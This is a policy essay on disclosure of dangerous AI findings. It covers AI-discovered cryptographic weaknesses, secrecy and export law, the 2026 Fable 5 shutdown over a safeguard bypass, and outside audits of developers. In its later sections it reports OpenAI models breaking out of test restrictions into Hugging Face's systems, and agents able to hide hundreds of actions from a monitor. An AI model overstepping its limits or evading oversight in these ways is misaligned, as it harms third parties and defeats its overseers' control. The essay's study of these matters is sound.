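Denying rumours can also give information away. On 4 December, Martin Shkreli claimed online that someone had proved that ordinary computers can efficiently solve every problem that quantum computers can, which would have been disastrous for RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Mark Chen of OpenAI flatly denied it. The denial was reasonable because the claim could have caused harm, but if OpenAI denies the next false rumour and stays silent about a later one, people will draw conclusions from the silence. A company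 can avoid this by refusing to comment on any rumour, but that allows many frightening rumours to persist.

Attackers probably gained little from learning which algorithms to suspect. RSA and elliptic curves protect so much that anyone looking for a valuable weakness would have started there. Knowing that a search can succeed is probably more useful to them, which is the idea hazard that Bostrom described. The companies' decision to withhold exact dates makes sense for the same reason. If attackers knew when a company found a weakness, they could guess which generation of model was good enough to find it.

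The NSA probably could not have conveyed the extra urgency without revealing that there was a secret. The government could have hidden more by presenting the warning as ordinary advice about quantum computers, but the NSA had given that advice for years without persuading everyone to hurry. This time it mentioned the AI discoveries, and experts noticed that this was "not business as usual", as the developer Filippo Valsorda put it.

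### Will adversaries find the same thing?

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. OpenAI and Anthropic cite her to defend testing their models on cryptography. If they stopped, people who want to exploit a weakness might be the first to find it.

Their own experience supports her. Two companies found weaknesses separately within "recent months", and VandeHei reports that Google told the government about similar progress, though to a lesser extent. The companies don't say whether they found the same weaknesses. If they did, rediscovery took less time than the two-year average assumed in the earlier calculations. Other laboratories with good enough models could soon make similar findings.

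But Goldwasser's argument is about doing research and doesn't settle whether to publish the results. A company can look for weaknesses, tell the government and keep the method secret, as these two have. If she is right about adversaries, though, the companies have little reason to expect they can keep the results to themselves until everyone has migrated.

The reported request for a pause stems from a different concern. According to VandeHei, some intelligence officials worry that China could steal the companies' work. A pause reduces that risk because China can't steal attacks the companies haven't developed, but it doesn't stop an adversary from developing them independently. Which danger is greater depends on how well the companies protect their files and how far behind their foreign competitors are, and the public knows little about either.

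A small dedicated team, which the NSA reportedly wanted, seems better than halting the research completely. Fewer people could leak the work or have it stolen from them, and the team could still tell defenders how quickly the danger was growing.

### How much should a warning reveal?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, criticised the official communications on the evening of 2 December. He wanted to know which algorithms were affected and how large the effect was.

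Knowing which algorithms are affected would help defenders set priorities. If only one elliptic curve were weak, a company might be able to switch to another in days and complete the larger migration later. Without that information, everyone has to treat every older algorithm as equally urgent, including organisations that may not be affected.

The size of the effect could matter even more. Suppose breaking an algorithm used to take 2¹²⁸ steps, and an attacker's computers can do 10¹⁵ steps a second. A new attack that takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps would run for about 40 million years, while one that takes 2⁷⁰ would run for about two weeks. "No immediate threat" is accurate for the first attack, but for the second only if it also needs something no attacker has yet.

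Publishing a precise figure is risky because it gives rival researchers a target, as Google's did in March. The companies could instead publish a minimum, such as "we know of no attack that takes fewer than 2⁹⁰ steps", and update it every few months. Defenders would learn how much time they had, without the companies revealing anything to rivals except that they knew of no faster attack.

The arguments for and against naming the algorithms are more evenly matched. Attackers who have already guessed RSA or elliptic curves would learn little from the names, but they would learn much more from a specific curve or key length. The companies could reasonably share that detail first with the people who maintain browsers, operating systems and payment networks. Buterin's demand is most justified for the general family of algorithms, which outsiders have mostly worked out already.

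### Publishing the attacks that failed

On 20 November, before the rumours spread, the cryptographer Chris Peikert, a member of CIRG, called on AI companies to report failed attacks as well as successful ones, and to give academic cryptographers access to their best models. He argued that uncertainty about what AI can do "muddies decisions about which schemes to trust" and could lead people to abandon sound ones.

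A failed attack is evidence that a scheme is secure only if readers know how hard the attacker tried. Suppose cryptographers think there is a 10% chance that a scheme has a serious hidden weakness. If a thorough search that would find such a weakness 60% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4%. If a quick search that would find it 5% of the time finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 9.5%. CIRG therefore asked companies to share what they tried, which systems resisted attack and how much effort they devoted to each.

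In November, Anthropic reported that it had found no better attack with ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice scheme, and no better quantum attack on the unstructured ones. CIRG considered this meaningful evidence that the unstructured schemes are secure. The report helped defenders choose between structured and unstructured lattices. It gave attackers no method to copy, although it may have saved them some wasted effort.

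A company that reports its failed attempts to find weaknesses could reveal the successes it wants to hide. If it published monthly results for 20 algorithms and one month listed only 19, attackers would know which algorithm to examine. Publishing each month's results a year late would make a gap less useful to attackers, but would also leave defenders relying on old information. A company could instead give complete results to a group like CIRG, which could publish general conclusions about which families of algorithms are resisting attack. CIRG would first need rules for handling secrets and some assurance that companies were showing it everything.

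## What governments can require or forbid

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to withhold their cryptographic findings after consulting the American government. Officials would have had few ways to stop either company from publishing, because American law gives them strong powers over the government's own secrets and over exports, but weak ones over what private researchers publish.

### Classification

The federal government classifies information as confidential, secret or top secret, and can create compartments within those levels. To open a document, an official needs both the right clearance and a work-related reason.

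Classification suits AI findings badly. The executive order that governs it lets officials classify only information that the government owns, produces, commissions or controls, and bars them from classifying basic research that has no clear connection to national security. Officials therefore usually can't classify what a company discovers about its own model at its own expense. Clearances also go almost entirely to American citizens. If the government did classify a finding about a virus, most of the world's virologists could not read it, and neither could many of the developer's own staff.

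Two US laws allow the government to keep private research secret. Under the Atomic Energy Act, some information about nuclear weapons is secret as soon as it exists, even if a private researcher produced it. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the patent office can forbid an applicant to disclose an invention for a year at a time. In 1978 it issued such an order to George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had designed an encryption device, but withdrew it after protests. Neither law would do much to keep a dangerous AI finding secret, because the first covers only nuclear subjects and a researcher can avoid the second by not applying for a patent.

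After such disputes, a study group recommended in 1981 that cryptographers voluntarily show their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes but not require them.

### Conditions on research money

Governments can attach conditions to the research they fund. Under a 1985 presidential directive, still the starting point for American policy, the results of federally funded basic research should generally stay open, and classification is the normal way to control them if security requires it. Later rules for the life sciences added options between openness and classification, such as agreeing in advance how scientists will communicate a risky result.

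Grant terms can support tiered release well, because an agency can ask for different treatment of a summary, a dataset and a laboratory protocol. But in 1991 a federal court ruled that a clause in a contract for artificial-heart research violated the researchers' freedom of speech. Stanford University had refused the contract because officials could have blocked it from publishing preliminary findings. Funding terms also do little to constrain a company that pays for its own research, as the leading AI developers mostly do.

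### Stopping publication in court

American courts presume that a prior restraint, an order that forbids publication in advance, is unconstitutional. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not overcome that presumption.

The government had more success in 1979, when a judge temporarily blocked *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had used unclassified sources and interviews. Officials had offered to help rewrite the article without the sensitive parts, but the magazine refused. About six months later, a newspaper printed a letter containing similar information. The government dropped the case and the article appeared.

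That case concerned thermonuclear weapons, and the government had a statute to rely on, but independent rediscovery still ended it within months. The government would have a weaker argument for blocking an AI company's paper on a software flaw, and probably less time before someone else found the flaw. A court order also binds only the people it names, so it would not stop a second laboratory from publishing the same result.

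Researchers can give up some of this protection by contract. In 1980 the Supreme Court enforced a former intelligence officer's promise to submit his writing for review. A vetted reader who signs a secrecy agreement is in a similar position, so contracts are a much more reliable basis than injunctions for a restricted tier.

### Why export law favours full publication

American export controls cover information as well as goods. The rules define "technology" as information necessary to develop, make or use a controlled item, and giving it to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Most scientific information doesn't need a licence, but some technical details about dangerous pathogens and weapons do.

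A broad exemption covers information that anyone can obtain. Another covers fundamental research, meaning work whose results scientists ordinarily publish, as long as the researchers have not accepted commercial or security restrictions on publishing it.

These exemptions can discourage caution, because sharing research selectively can carry more legal risk than publishing it openly. Suppose a virologist in Boston writes a protocol that falls under the controls. In most circumstances she can post the whole thing online without a licence. If she instead sends it to 20 laboratories abroad that each promise to keep it secret, she may need permission for every country involved.

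Export licences can name the recipient, the material and the conditions of use, so in principle they can support fine-grained tiers of access. They work best when there are few readers and access is not urgent. Badly drafted controls can also restrict defenders. In 2013 the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among exporting countries, added "intrusion software" to its list. Katie Moussouris, who later helped renegotiate it, writes in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the wording accidentally covered reporting software flaws and responding to attacks. Negotiators needed years to win exemptions for defensive work.

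### The bird-flu papers of 2011 and 2012

Influenza research provided the fullest test of whether a government can restrict finished research to selected readers. H5N1 bird flu had killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections, but it rarely spread between people. In 2011, two teams with American funding altered viruses so that they spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin sent one to *Nature*.

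The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts, to review both papers. In December 2011, officials announced the board's advice that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The board had never before asked for cuts of this kind.

The board could only advise. Fouchier worked in another country and neither paper was classified, so withholding the details depended on everyone's cooperation. The journals were willing to consider it, but the editor of *Science* wanted a written plan for giving the details to responsible scientists who needed them. Health officials could use the mutations to judge whether viruses in poultry were becoming more dangerous, and vaccine researchers had similar reasons to want them. The government promised to work out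 a system for sharing them.

It ran into several legal problems:

- **Export controls:** once the authors accepted restrictions, they could no longer rely on the exemptions for published and fundamental research. Sending the details to foreign scientists could therefore require licences.
- **Freedom of information:** if a federal agency held the full papers, someone could request them, and the agency might not have had firm grounds to refuse.
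- **Control of the list:** no organisation had the authority to decide which scientists worldwide had a legitimate need, or to punish one who passed the details on.

A list of approved readers drawn up in Washington could also have damaged an international agreement on sharing virus samples. Fouchier had started from an Indonesian virus. Indonesia had stopped sharing samples in 2007 because it thought rich countries took the benefits, and governments had agreed on new terms only in May 2011.

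In January 2012, flu researchers began a 60-day pause on this kind of experiment, which they eventually extended to a year. In February, participants at a WHO meeting in Geneva, most of them flu specialists, concluded that nobody could set up a restricted system quickly enough. They preferred that both papers be published in full after a delay.

The NSABB met again at the end of March to consider revised papers. Fouchier had clarified that his virus was less deadly than many had assumed, because ferrets that caught it through the air did not die. The board also heard more about how the mutations could help surveillance. It voted unanimously for publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for publishing Fouchier's. One dissenter, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to produce that result.

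Fouchier still needed permission from his own government. Dutch officials decided that sending the manuscript to an American journal was an export under European rules, so he applied for a licence under protest and received it in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both with their methods. A Dutch court later agreed that the licence had been necessary, but an appeal court set that judgment aside in 2015 without deciding whether Fouchier had needed one.

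The new data gave the board a legitimate reason to change its mind, so the legal obstacles don't explain the whole reversal, but they did remove the option it had originally wanted. By March the practical choice was between publishing everything and keeping the details from nearly everyone, including the people watching for the next pandemic. Microsoft's team faced a similar choice over its protein-design data in 2025, but it had found a custodian for the data before it published, whereas in 2012 the government was still trying to create one while two journals waited.

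On the day the board's March meeting began, the government issued a policy for future cases. If an agency could not reduce a project's risks in other ways, it could classify the work, stop funding it, or ask the researchers to remove details voluntarily. The policy did not create a way to share the removed details.

### The report behind the Fable 5 order

In June 2026 officials used export controls against a commercial AI model because of a safety finding that hardly anyone had read. On 9 June Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners.

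Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and described it in a private report. Amazon called officials about it on the evening of 11 June, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, and at least five other companies called that night or the next morning. A source at Anthropic said that at 1 p.m. on 12 June officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and did not explain the threat.

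Anthropic kept both models running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a Commerce Department letter that barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

| Who | Had they read the report? | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|
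| Government officials | Amazon had shared it with them | The bypass was a threat to national security |
| Anthropic | Yes, or at least the report it believed was behind the order | The bypass was narrow and the flaws it turned up were minor |
| Katie Moussouris, founder of Luta Security | Yes, at Anthropic's request | The model had done ordinary defensive work |
| About 100 security professionals who signed an open letter | Generally not | Other models could do similar things, so the order hurt defenders |
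| The public | No | – |

The two sides disagreed about what the report showed. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the bypass had enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that officials also thought the bypass opened up the more powerful model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the demonstration had identified a few simple, already known flaws that other public models could also find.

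Officials said Anthropic had brushed them off. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything and had received no details to act on.

Moussouris seems to have been the only outside expert who read the report. She wrote that the researchers had used code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. If so, the report is little evidence of whether the bypass would help someone find unknown flaws in real software. However, Anthropic had chosen her, and an unnamed source close to the administration's thinking dismissed her as a "radical Democrat", according to Kahn (2026). The open letter doesn't settle the matter either, because people who hadn't read the report could discuss only what AI models do in general.

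The best evidence came later, in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), which reported that several less capable models had found the same flaws. Amazon's researchers had also obtained one piece of code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe ask what attackers could already do without the finding, and these results strongly suggest that the bypass added little. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself, and its statement of 12 June had not mentioned the exploit code.

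### Was using the model an export?

Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it now needs a licence. The department often sends these letters to stop sales of chip technology to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Bloomberg, not the government, published the letter on 16 June.

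The legal difficulty was that customers who type questions into Fable 5 never receive the model. Commerce's rules count the "release" of technology to a foreigner as an export, but the department had explained that potential access alone is not a release. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called it a considerable stretch to treat a chatbot's reply as a release of the model. It also noted that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, although the order applied to foreigners from every country.

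Rozenshtein thought it plausible that the government had authority, at least over the model's files. He also raised the possibility that a model's answers could be controlled technology if they contained information needed for, say, cyberattack software. If so, a confidential research report with the same content could also need a licence, while a published one would normally be exempt. A lawyer at Centre Law Group found the government's case persuasive, arguing that officials should stop a dangerous export first and debate the technical merits afterwards. A customer sued on 23 June, but the controls ended a week later.

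### How the controls ended

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations. On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 no longer needed a licence, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick said officials had spent the time ensuring that it was in "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

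Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. It admits that the filter also blocks harmless programming requests more often, roughly as Moussouris had predicted any fix would. The company promised to give the government earlier access to its strongest models, report significant bypasses quickly, and share its reports on attackers before publishing them.

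It also began work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for such findings. The draft scores a bypass on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's tests, Amazon's finding would score low on added ability. An agreed scale might have given officials and the company something more specific to argue about on 12 June, although experts could still disagree about the scores.

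The June order shows that export controls can be both crude and flexible. The original letter in effect allowed either full access or none. Two weeks later, officials were approving a list of organisations for access. They also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to DW. Both measures created tiers of access to a model, but the order did not restrict Amazon's report, which stayed private because the people who had it chose not to publish it.

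The R Street Institute criticised the government for acting without published criteria. If officials publish no criteria, a researcher who privately warns them about a bypass can't predict whether they will arrange a repair or shut the product down. A developer who fears a shutdown will want researchers to report only to the company. Officials could reduce both problems by publishing their criteria for acting and stating which ones a finding met, without revealing the bypass technique.

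### What developers must publish

Other laws instead require developers to disclose safety findings. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027. The European Union's code of practice is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
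|---|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | A safety framework, and a report with each new model that summarises tests for catastrophic risk | Much the same as in California | Summaries of the framework and model report, where these are needed to assess or reduce risks |
| What developers may remove | Details whose release would harm trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security | Much the same as in California | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
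| What regulators get in confidence | Summaries of catastrophic risks from models used inside the company, and reports of serious incidents | Reports of serious incidents | The full framework and model report, and reports of serious incidents |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

The two state laws place their most extensive duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California can fine these developers up to $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue.

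The California law sensibly requires a developer that redacts material to describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it removed and why, and to keep the full version for five years. If a company blacks out the prompts from a test of whether its model helps with viruses, readers will at least learn that prompts are missing and that the stated reason is public safety, not trade secrets. But no state official automatically receives the full version, so the company is the first judge of its own redactions. The law also sets no date for reconsidering them.

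The European code comes closer to a real system of tiers. The EU's AI Office receives the detailed report, including at least five randomly chosen questions and answers from each relevant test. With these, its officials can make checks that ordinary readers of the MLCommons jailbreak scores can't. The value of these checks depends on whether the office has enough specialists to read the reports.

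California also exempts its confidential reports from the state's public-records law. The exemption took only a sentence or two of legislation, and it removes one of the obstacles federal officials faced in 2012.

All these rules address risks from a developer's models, so they fit less well when a model discovers something dangerous about the outside world. Under California's definition, a catastrophic risk can come from a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's control. A mathematical weakness in encryption, found by a model under human supervision, doesn't clearly fit any of these categories, so a company could obey the law without reporting the weakness to the state.

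### What Congress might add

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals for regulating the most advanced models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each proposal would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Its July version would require developers to publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent review, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). That version would also have displaced the frontier-safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. A November revision would let state laws stand if they are more protective, according to *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026).

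The MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Whether this allowed tiered release would depend on the terms of the licences. The power to license would be much more useful if a regulator could approve a model for hospitals and software maintainers first, instead of only approving or refusing its release to everyone.

The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone uses them, including the companies' own staff. The evaluators would probably see dangerous findings months before outsiders do, so the rules on whom they could tell would matter a great deal. Most of the draft's measures would start only 18 months after it passed.

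A statute could also have made the June dispute easier to judge. The July version of FRONTIER would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill's text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Nothing that Anthropic or Moussouris described in Amazon's report comes near that threshold. But it would bind officials only when they used the suspension power, so they could still send another private letter unless Congress also narrowed the export rules.

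## How outsiders check findings that developers withhold

Under California's law, a developer decides which parts of its own safety report are too dangerous to publish, and it may have other reasons to hide them. For example, publishing an account of how a model got out of its test environment could help an attacker, but it could also delay a launch or provide evidence for a lawsuit. A reader who sees only a blacked-out paragraph can't tell why the developer removed it.

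Safety incidents can expose AI developers to legal risk. In July 2026, OpenAI models bypassed restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the break-in as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

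### Bad news that stayed inside

OpenAI, like Google DeepMind, has reportedly held back unflattering research. *Wired* reported in December 2025 that OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish research on economic harm from AI. Tom Cunningham, an economist there, had left after telling colleagues that his team was torn between doing rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. OpenAI replied that it had widened the scope of its economic research.

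Governments can have the same conflict of interest. In October 2024, the American standards agency NIST helped run a two-day exercise in which teams of researchers attacked several AI systems. They found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave, for example by leaking personal data. NIST wrote a report but never published it. In *Inside the US Government's Unpublished Report on AI Safety* (2025), *Wired* quoted unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said NIST had held back this and other AI documents for fear of clashing with the incoming Trump administration. None of them said the attacks were too dangerous to publish, though nobody outside government can confirm the motive they gave.

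Outsiders can measure how much companies publish more easily than they can find out why companies withhold the rest. For the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, researchers at Stanford and other universities scored 13 companies on what they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power, risks and how people use their models. Companies received one point for each of 100 indicators they satisfied. The average score was 40, down from 58 a year earlier, although the indicators and the list of companies had also changed. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

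The Index measures openness, so a high score doesn't mean that a company's models are safe. The score also doesn't show whether a company had a good reason for leaving something out, which someone can judge only by reading what the company withheld.

### A public version and a full one

Anthropic publishes a redacted risk report and, so that outsiders can check what it withholds, shows the full one to chosen reviewers, who publish their own conclusions about the risk. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive.

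The nonprofit METR, which tests advanced AI models, has done several of these reviews. For its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR saw a version that included five passages Anthropic had cut from the public one. It also saw a draft of an internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR tried to mark each place where unpublished evidence had influenced its conclusions. When Anthropic planned changes to the report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences so that readers could see which of its opinions had changed.

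The August report led to a public disagreement. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. METR had read the private version of the report and a lot of other unpublished data, so Anthropic could not dismiss the disagreement by saying METR lacked the facts.

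Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from that review, but METR could disclose whether it had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, opens with a similar statement that nothing important to the conclusions was redacted, except where the report notes otherwise. Readers who trust METR then need not worry about most of the redactions.

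The arrangement depends heavily on that trust because the developer chooses the reviewer. It has also had only an easy test so far, since METR and Anthropic agreed on the main question. A company that had to choose between a profitable launch and heeding a reviewer's warning would have much more reason to pick a lenient reviewer or remove too much text.

### How much a reviewer needs to see

A reviewer who can only type questions into a chatbot may miss a great deal. If the model refuses to help with a virus, for example, the reviewer may not be able to tell whether it could have helped. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access to help companies and reviewers describe what a test could have found.

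| Level | What the reviewer can do with the model | What the company explains | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Ask questions and read the answers, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Very little | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Also see some of its inner workings, such as the probability it gave each possible word | A substantial amount | A model that is significantly more capable than the last |
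| AL3 | See all of its inner workings and train it further | Nearly everything relevant | A major advance, or a release decision that depends on the test |

At AL3, a reviewer could train the model to stop refusing requests and then test what information it can provide. But the reviewer would also learn how to defeat the model's safeguards, and might later work for a rival developer.

The European Union's code of practice asks developers to give outside reviewers "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. Charnock and colleagues match their access levels to the code's three descriptions of appropriate practice, which run from "best practice" through "the state of the art" to "more innovative" methods. They also treat time as a separate part of access. Apollo Research and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. A reviewer with four days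 may have to report the first results of a broken test that they could have fixed and rerun if they had a month.

These levels describe access to a model, but the Hugging Face break-in also depended on how OpenAI monitored and contained its models. In an embedded assessment, reviewers work inside the company and can examine those arrangements too. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, date the first to March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating the break-in. They couldn't question the model involved, and the volume of material led them to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

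### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In September 2026, the chief executives of both companies promised to let outside assessors work inside them, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised "employee-like access". But NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* cites a Reuters report that, in negotiations, both companies sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Reviewers often need such valuable information to judge a risk.

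Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | Anthropic's terms for METR | OpenAI's terms for its four assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Six METR employees see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, but not customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | Varies by assessor: selected models and records for Apollo and Transluce, one large training run for METR |
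| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrowly defined cuts, which METR can question publicly | OpenAI can ask Apollo and Transluce to remove confidential information, and both can explain how this affected their conclusions |
| Delay | No reported right to delay publication | A "responsible disclosure" period |
| Right to publish | Anthropic can't veto findings about risks, incidents or practices | Apollo and Transluce write their own reports, with limits on what staff tell Apollo and on Transluce's results for unreleased models |

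The biggest difference is access. METR's team at Anthropic can look around, while OpenAI's assessors mostly investigate questions agreed in advance. At OpenAI, METR can set its own priorities within one training run, but OpenAI acknowledged that this covers less than METR had proposed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. This omission is serious because outsiders can't easily check compliance any other way.

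In *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Mother Jones objects that OpenAI also approves many of the people who carry out the work. The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI, but Transluce's published terms confirm that OpenAI's approval applies to Transluce staff. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

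Some delay in publishing findings is reasonable. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's principles for assessors, published in September, included time to fix a problem before the public hears about it. If an assessor finds a way for AI agents to hide from a monitor, waiting for a fix before publishing is ordinary coordinated disclosure. But the company that has to fix the flaw is also the one the report would embarrass. A fixed limit, like the one Project Zero gives software vendors, would allow time for the repair without letting the company wait until people lose interest.

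The limit on publishing findings about unreleased models is harder to defend. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce will study at least one model that only OpenAI's staff can use, but can't publish results about it. The models that broke into Hugging Face were in internal testing at the time. If Transluce found that a similar model deceived its testers, it could tell a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive its unredacted findings, but couldn't tell Hugging Face or the public.

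Goodfire studies what happens inside models during training, and OpenAI describes its own researchers as the "primary audience" for this work. Goodfire will publish some of what it learns, but its role is closer to consulting than to an independent check.

Anthropic gives some outside evaluators less freedom to publish than OpenAI gives Apollo. It is developing three tiers for its evaluators. In the first, they do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. In the second, they get more access and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly. The third, which includes METR, has similar publication rights and employee-like access. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is in the first tier, although it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, a subject on which a mistaken reassurance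 could do great harm.

### From silence to a detailed report

Charnock and colleagues set out four levels of public reporting in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.

| What the developer or reviewer publishes | What a reader learns |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Not even that a review took place |
| A statement that a review occurred | That someone looked, but not what they found |
| A summary report | The main findings, with little evidence |
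| A detailed report | The findings, the evidence for them and the limits of the review |

Announcing an outside review without releasing its findings can mislead people. The announcement makes a company sound responsible whether the reviewer found no problems or serious ones, so it deserves little weight until the findings are published.

METR and Redwood's other review at OpenAI last summer reached the third level. Between 21 July and 11 August, they examined the company's system for monitoring AI agents and found a way agents could have hidden hundreds of actions from the system. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the reviewers agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the reviewers had no independent right to disclose what it cut. OpenAI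 said it had repaired its production safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't verified the repairs.

Announcing a review in advance still helps, because people notice if no report appears. Suppose 100 reviews take place and 20 of them find a serious problem. The companies block half of those 20, and a tenth of the 80 favourable reviews go unpublished for unrelated reasons, such as a reviewer changing jobs. The public then sees 82 reports, of which 10 (12%) contain bad news, and may conclude that serious problems are rarer than they are. Of the 18 missing reports, 10 (56%) contain bad news. Outsiders could treat each missing report as a warning if the companies had announced all 100 reviews in advance, but without any announcements they would not know that reports were missing.

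Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive information under a narrow rule, but the reviewer would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction affected the conclusions. The developer would then publish what it plans to do about each recommendation. Charnock and colleagues also want one senior employee to be formally responsible for the response, and serious unresolved problems to go to the board or a similar body. These steps would make it harder for a developer to promise changes after a critical report and then not follow through.

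### Does candour require secrecy?

Companies can reply that outsiders learn more if they agree to limit what they publish. A developer that expects embarrassing logs to reach newspapers or prosecutors will let fewer people see its logs, and may stop writing them. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers worry about assessors finding improprieties with legal or reputational consequences, and suggest agreeing in advance how to handle findings, redactions and legal demands for documents.

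The summer review gives this argument some support. OpenAI gave the reviewers access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, and they found things an outsider would have struggled to find. Perhaps OpenAI would have refused this access if they had insisted on publishing all 61 pages. If so, it was better to publish only a summary than to do a superficial review and publish it in full.

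But the argument is much stronger for keeping evidence private than for keeping conclusions private. A company can reasonably ask a reviewer not to publish its source code or name the engineer who made a mistake. The reviewer can honor both requests and still report that the monitoring system failed. METR's work with Anthropic also weighs against the idea that companies will cooperate only in return for discretion. Anthropic gave METR more access in October, after several published reviews. However, Anthropic may be more willing to cooperate than its competitors, and the reviews had been mostly favorable.

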